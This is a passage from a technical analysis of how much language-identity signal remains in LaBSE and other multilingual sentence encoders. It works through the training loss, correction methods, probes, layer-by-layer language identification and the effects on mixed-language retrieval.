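The sum runs over the wrong candidates y, and the scaling factor κ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in score. The full loss adds the same expression with the two sides swapped.

The additive margin m, set to 0.3, lowers the translation's score during training, so the translation has to outscore the other candidates by more. In a version of the encoder without masked-word pretraining, adding the margin raised accuracy from 66.7% to 86.9% at finding translations among millions of United Nations sentences.

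### How strongly the loss penalizes a language offset

The following is an inference from the loss Feng and colleagues use, because they don't analyse language offsets. Suppose that a sentence and its translation have the same meaning vector, that unrelated sentences have perpendicular meaning vectors, and that the language offsets are perpendicular to every meaning vector.

If every candidate is in German, the offsets add the same amount, s(English)·s(German), to every score. This amount cancels out of the loss, as it does out of a ranking in a one-language pool. The offset still raises the loss, because each vector has length 1 and the part that encodes language leaves less for meaning. If the offset makes up a share p of each vector's squared length, the translation's lead over an unrelated candidate shrinks from 1 to 1 − p. The table gives the resulting loss for 4,095 wrong candidates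 and κ = 10.

| Share of squared length taken by the offset | Loss without margin | Loss with margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 30% | 1.55 | 4.33 |

An offset increases the loss more with the margin than without it. Going from no offset to 10% adds 0.24 to the loss without the margin and 0.86 with it.

The size of the penalty depends on whether Feng and colleagues multiply one or both embeddings in each pair by 10, which the description of the training doesn't specify. Scaling one multiplies the scores by 10, and scaling both multiplies them by 100. With κ = 100, every loss in the table would be practically zero, and the offset would add no penalty. The calculation also assumes that the margin is applied before scaling, because a margin of 0.3 would have little effect on scores of up to 10.

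When all the candidates in a batch are in one language, the loss also does not push the English and German offsets together. The offsets affect the loss only through their lengths, so the loss is the same whether they are equal or opposite.

In batches that mix languages, the loss also pushes the languages somewhat towards equal scores against English. Suppose French vectors score 0.1 higher than Hindi ones against any English sentence. When the correct translation is Hindi, each French candidate then counts about 2.7 times as much in the loss (with κ = 10) as it would if the two languages scored equally.

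Feng and colleagues don't state how their batches mix languages. The only hint is the phrase "es batches" in their description of an experiment with harder wrong candidates for Spanish, which suggests that each core worked on one language at a time. If the cores worked on different languages, an English sentence had 127 wrong candidates in its translation's language and up to 3,968 in others.

Even a fully mixed batch may omit the comparison that matters most for same-language bias. Wrong candidates always come from the other side of the pairs, and the Spanish experiment puts English on the source side. If English was always on that side, no English sentence was ever a wrong candidate for another English sentence. The network would then never have had to rank a Hindi translation above an unrelated English text, as it must in a mixed-language pool.

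Unlike LAReQA's X-X encoder, LaBSE gains nothing in training by keeping languages apart, because the right answer is in another language and the source sentence doesn't indicate which one. However, the loss may be too weak to remove an offset between languages. If this reasoning is right, the largest remaining offset should be between English and the other languages. No published measurement appears to test this.

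### Centering LaBSE on Tatoeba

Xie and colleagues applied the same corrections to LaBSE as to the masked-word encoders. The table shows how often each version found the right translation on Tatoeba, averaged over 36 languages.

| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.47% |
| Centering | 95.56% |
| LIR, 1 direction | 95.63% |
| LIR, 15 directions | 95.56% |
| LSAR | 95.54% |

Centering raised accuracy in 17 languages, lowered it in 13 and left six unchanged. Javanese accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain. Its accuracy rose from 85.37% to 87.80%, or five more correct answers out of 205. Without Javanese, the average would have risen by about 0.02 points.

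LaBSE could still have language offsets despite the lack of improvement. Suppose its vectors had no offset, and we added the same long vector, perpendicular to all the sentence vectors, to every Hindi sentence's vector. Every Hindi candidate's cosine with an English sentence would shrink by the same factor, leaving the ranking and the Tatoeba score unchanged. In a mixed-language pool, the same change could push every Hindi text below English ones.

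Xie and colleagues ran their mixed-language test only on versions of mBERT, so they have no such result for LaBSE. Tatoeba leaves little room for improvement, because fewer than one search in twenty fails before any correction. Some of those searches may fail because the sentences are ambiguous, and no change to the vectors would fix those failures.

High accuracy in one-language pools doesn't distinguish encoders well either. On 14 widely used languages, Feng and colleagues report the same Tatoeba accuracy, 95.3%, for LaBSE and LASER. The two differ on less common languages, and over all 112 languages LaBSE scores 83.7% and LASER 65.5%.

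### What clustering and classification detect

K-means finds almost no grouping by language in LaBSE. On a scale where 1 means the clusters match the languages perfectly, Xie and colleagues measured 0.034 for LaBSE, compared with 0.28 for mBERT and 0.25 for XLM-R. Centering raised LaBSE's score to 0.039, and LSAR lowered it to 0.031. Such small differences could come from the random start of K-means or from centroids that don't quite fit Tatoeba's short sentences.

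The language differences that remain in LaBSE are related to syntax. In the part of the vectors that LSAR removes, similarity to English correlated with syntactic similarity at 0.69, the same as in mBERT. The correlation uses cosines between average vectors, and cosines don't depend on vector length. LaBSE may therefore have kept the arrangement of the languages while greatly reducing the distances between them.

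Removing language signal with LSAR barely changes how accurately LaBSE classifies product reviews. With a classifier trained on English reviews, average accuracy over four languages was 82.05% before LSAR. Afterwards, it was 81.93% with language means from web text and 82.18% with means from Wikipedia.

LIR's effect was less predictable. Removing two directions per language lowered accuracy on French reviews from 84.27% to 78.37% when the directions came from web text, but only to 84.18% when they came from Wikipedia. The French directions from web text evidently carried information about whether a review was favourable. LaBSE has so little language signal to remove that trying to remove it can easily do more harm than good.

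### Product listings in three languages

Bohra and Bohra measured language signal in LaBSE directly, using the 20,000 English product listings and their machine translations. They trained a linear probe to tell English, Spanish and Japanese apart. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table compares LaBSE with multilingual-e5-large. Distances are cosine distances, and neighbour overlap is the number of products shared by two lists of ten nearest neighbours, divided by the number of distinct products across both lists.

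| Measure | LaBSE | multilingual-e5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| Distance from English to Spanish | 0.145 | 0.081 |
| Distance from English to Japanese | 0.165 | 0.113 |
| Distance between random listings | 0.679 | 0.246 |
| Neighbour overlap, English and Spanish | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Neighbour overlap, English and Japanese | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The probe made many more errors on LaBSE, but it still correctly identified the language of more than four in five listings. Bohra and Bohra point out that LaBSE nevertheless places translations no closer to their English originals than multilingual-e5-large does. LaBSE places them further away in raw cosine distance.

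The raw distances are misleading, however, because the two encoders use different scales. Multilingual-e5-large has a long shared mean that brings all its vectors close together, even those of unrelated products. Dividing by the distance between random listings corrects for this, since a shared mean affects neither squared distance. By this measure, LaBSE brings translations closer together than multilingual-e5-large does. A Spanish translation lies at 21% of the distance between random listings in LaBSE and 33% in multilingual-e5-large, and a Japanese translation lies at 24% and 46%.

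Neighbour overlap improved much less. A listing and its Spanish translation share about six of their ten nearest neighbours with both encoders. LaBSE does better for Japanese, but the products nearest to a listing still change considerably after translation. Part of the change must come from the translations themselves, some of which were cut short.

Bohra and Bohra also measured how widely each language spreads through each model's embedding space. They fitted a converter that assigns each embedding one of 256 initial codes, using 80% English listings and 10% each in Spanish and Japanese, then computed how many codes each language effectively used. In LaBSE, English used 101, Spanish 91 and Japanese 90, so the three languages spread about equally widely. This doesn't guarantee that a listing and its translation receive the same code. In multilingual-e5-large, the numbers were 76, 30 and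 16, which suggests that its Spanish and Japanese listings occupy small regions of their own.

### Identifying 204 languages, layer by layer

Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*. To compare LaBSE with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generative language model of similar size, they tried to identify languages from each model's first, middle and last layers. They used three collections of translated text: FLORES-200 with 204 languages, NTREX-128 with 128, and NusaX with 12, mostly local languages of Indonesia.

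One method was a linear probe. The other found a sentence's 256 nearest neighbours among 200 FLORES-200 sentences in each of the 204 languages and chose the most common language among those neighbours. The scores are F1 values from 0 to 100, which combine the share of a language's sentences that are correctly identified with the share of predictions of that language that are correct.

| Vectors | Layer | Linear, FLORES | Linear, NTREX | Linear, NusaX | Neighbours, FLORES | Neighbours, NTREX | Neighbours, NusaX |
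|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, CLS | First | 93.5 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 64.1 |
| LaBSE, CLS | Middle | 93.0 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 33.9 |
| LaBSE, CLS | Last | 30.0 | 22.9 | 56.0 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| LaBSE, mean | First | 95.1 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| LaBSE, mean | Middle | 94.2 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 45.4 |
| LaBSE, mean | Last | 70.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
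| Qwen2.5-0.5B, mean | First | 94.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, mean | Middle | 91.8 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, mean | Last | 92.5 | 90.3 | 88.8 | 71.7 | 81.9 | 29.4 |

A sentence's language is easy to identify from LaBSE's vectors up to the middle of the network, but much of that signal is gone by the last layer, where the translation loss applies. The loss acts on the CLS vector, which may be why the linear probe scores so much lower on it than on the average of the token vectors. Lopo and colleagues use mean-pooled figures in their main comparison, but the standard LaBSE embedding, which users would search with, is the CLS vector. On FLORES-200, the probe scores 30.0 on that vector, less than half its mean-pooled score but far above the about 0.5 expected from guessing among 204 languages.

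The conclusion that language identification drops by more than 90% in LaBSE's aligned layer is true only of the neighbour vote. On FLORES-200, the linear score drops by 25% from the first to the last layer with mean pooling and by 68% with the CLS vector.

The neighbour vote is a poor test for a weak language signal because the reference sentences are translations of one another. In a well-aligned encoder, the nearest neighbours of a sentence about football are the 204 translations of a reference sentence about football, one per language. Each language then gets about one vote, so the vote fails to identify the language. The low scores show that meaning affects which vectors are close more than language does, but the language may still be readable from the vectors. The score of 0.0 on NusaX is harder to explain, since guessing among 12 languages should sometimes be right. The cause may be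 how the program counted votes.

The raw cosine between translations is also a poor measure of how much language signal a layer contains. In LaBSE, the average cosine is nearly the same in the middle layer (0.758) and the last (0.754), although language is much harder to read from the last. In Qwen's middle layer, the average cosine is 0.922, yet the linear probe scores 91.8.

Much of the language signal remaining in LaBSE may come from languages it handles badly. It was built for 109 languages, so at least 95 of the 204 in FLORES-200 had no training data of their own. In the last layer, the languages whose sentences lay closest to their translations tended to have the lowest neighbour-vote scores, with a correlation of −0.71. A sentence in a poorly aligned language lies further from its translations, which makes its language easier to identify. The overall scores may therefore overstate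 how easily French or Hindi can be identified from LaBSE's embeddings. Results for LaBSE's training languages alone would show whether they do.

### Comparing scores across language pairs

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether language distorts similarity scores. They used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, in ten language combinations such as English–English, Spanish–Spanish and English–Turkish. They correlated the encoder's cosine similarities with the human ratings for each combination, then again for all the pairs pooled together.

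Pooling matters when an encoder gives some language combinations higher scores than others for the same similarity. If English–English pairs score 0.1 higher than equally similar English–Turkish pairs, the order within each combination doesn't change, but in the pooled set some English–English pairs rank above English–Turkish pairs that people judged more similar. This lowers the correlation. The table gives correlations multiplied by 100.

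| Encoder | Same-language pairs | Cross-language pairs | Average of all ten sets | Pooled set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 76.4 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 73.1 | −1.29 |
| LASER | 75.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | −0.92 |
| mUSE | 83.2 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 81.6 | −0.19 |
| Distilled XLM-R | 84.6 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 83.9 | −0.11 |

Only the drops for LaBSE and LASER were statistically significant. Reimers and Gurevych conclude that both encoders prefer certain language combinations. The effect is small, and LASER loses far more accuracy from switching from same-language to cross-language pairs than from pooling. An unbiased encoder might not match the average exactly, because pooling changes the mixture of ratings, but the other two encoders come close enough to make the average a reasonable reference.

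The distilled encoder's training explains its small bias well. Reimers and Gurevych trained XLM-R to reproduce an English encoder's vector for both an English sentence and its translation, minimizing the squared difference. A constant language offset adds its full squared length to this loss, so training directly discourages it. LaBSE's ranking loss only requires the translation to score higher than the other candidates. But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because mUSE also learned to rank translations. mUSE covered only 16 languages and also trained on similar but incorrect translations, either of which could have helped.

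Reimers and Gurevych also plotted LaBSE's vectors for English sentences and their Russian translations along the two directions of greatest variation, and the languages separated sharply. This result can be consistent with the near-zero clustering score on Tatoeba, because the offset between two languages lies along one direction, while differences in meaning are spread over hundreds. That direction can therefore have more variation than any other and still account for only a small part of the distance between sentences.

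### When the remaining signal matters

A linear probe can still identify the language of most product listings from their LaBSE vectors, so anyone who needs vectors that don't reveal language would have to erase that signal explicitly. For search in one language, the Tatoeba results give no reason to correct for it.

In a mixed-language pool, a constant offset between languages can favor texts in the query's language over texts in another. For vectors of length 1, this advantage cannot on average exceed the average cosine distance between translations. For English and Spanish product listings in LaBSE, the limit is 0.145, while a translation scores on average about 0.53 higher than a random listing. The offset could still reorder products that are nearly equally relevant, but it is unlikely to rank many unrelated ones above a translation. In multilingual-e5-large, the limit is 0.081 and the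 translation's lead is only about 0.17, so a smaller offset can disrupt the ranking more.

This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that LaBSE favours the question's language far less often than multilingual-e5-large does, though still more often than chance. None of these experiments subtracted language means from LaBSE embeddings in a mixed-language pool, so we don't know whether doing so would remove the remaining preference.

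Small offsets affect a fixed score threshold more than they affect a ranking. Feng and colleagues collected translations from the web by pairing each Chinese or German sentence with its nearest English neighbour and keeping pairs that scored at least 0.6. An offset that lowers every score for one language pair by 0.03 wouldn't change which neighbour is nearest, but it would discard the pairs that would otherwise have scored between 0.60 and 0.63. A separate threshold for each language pair would avoid this without changing the vectors.
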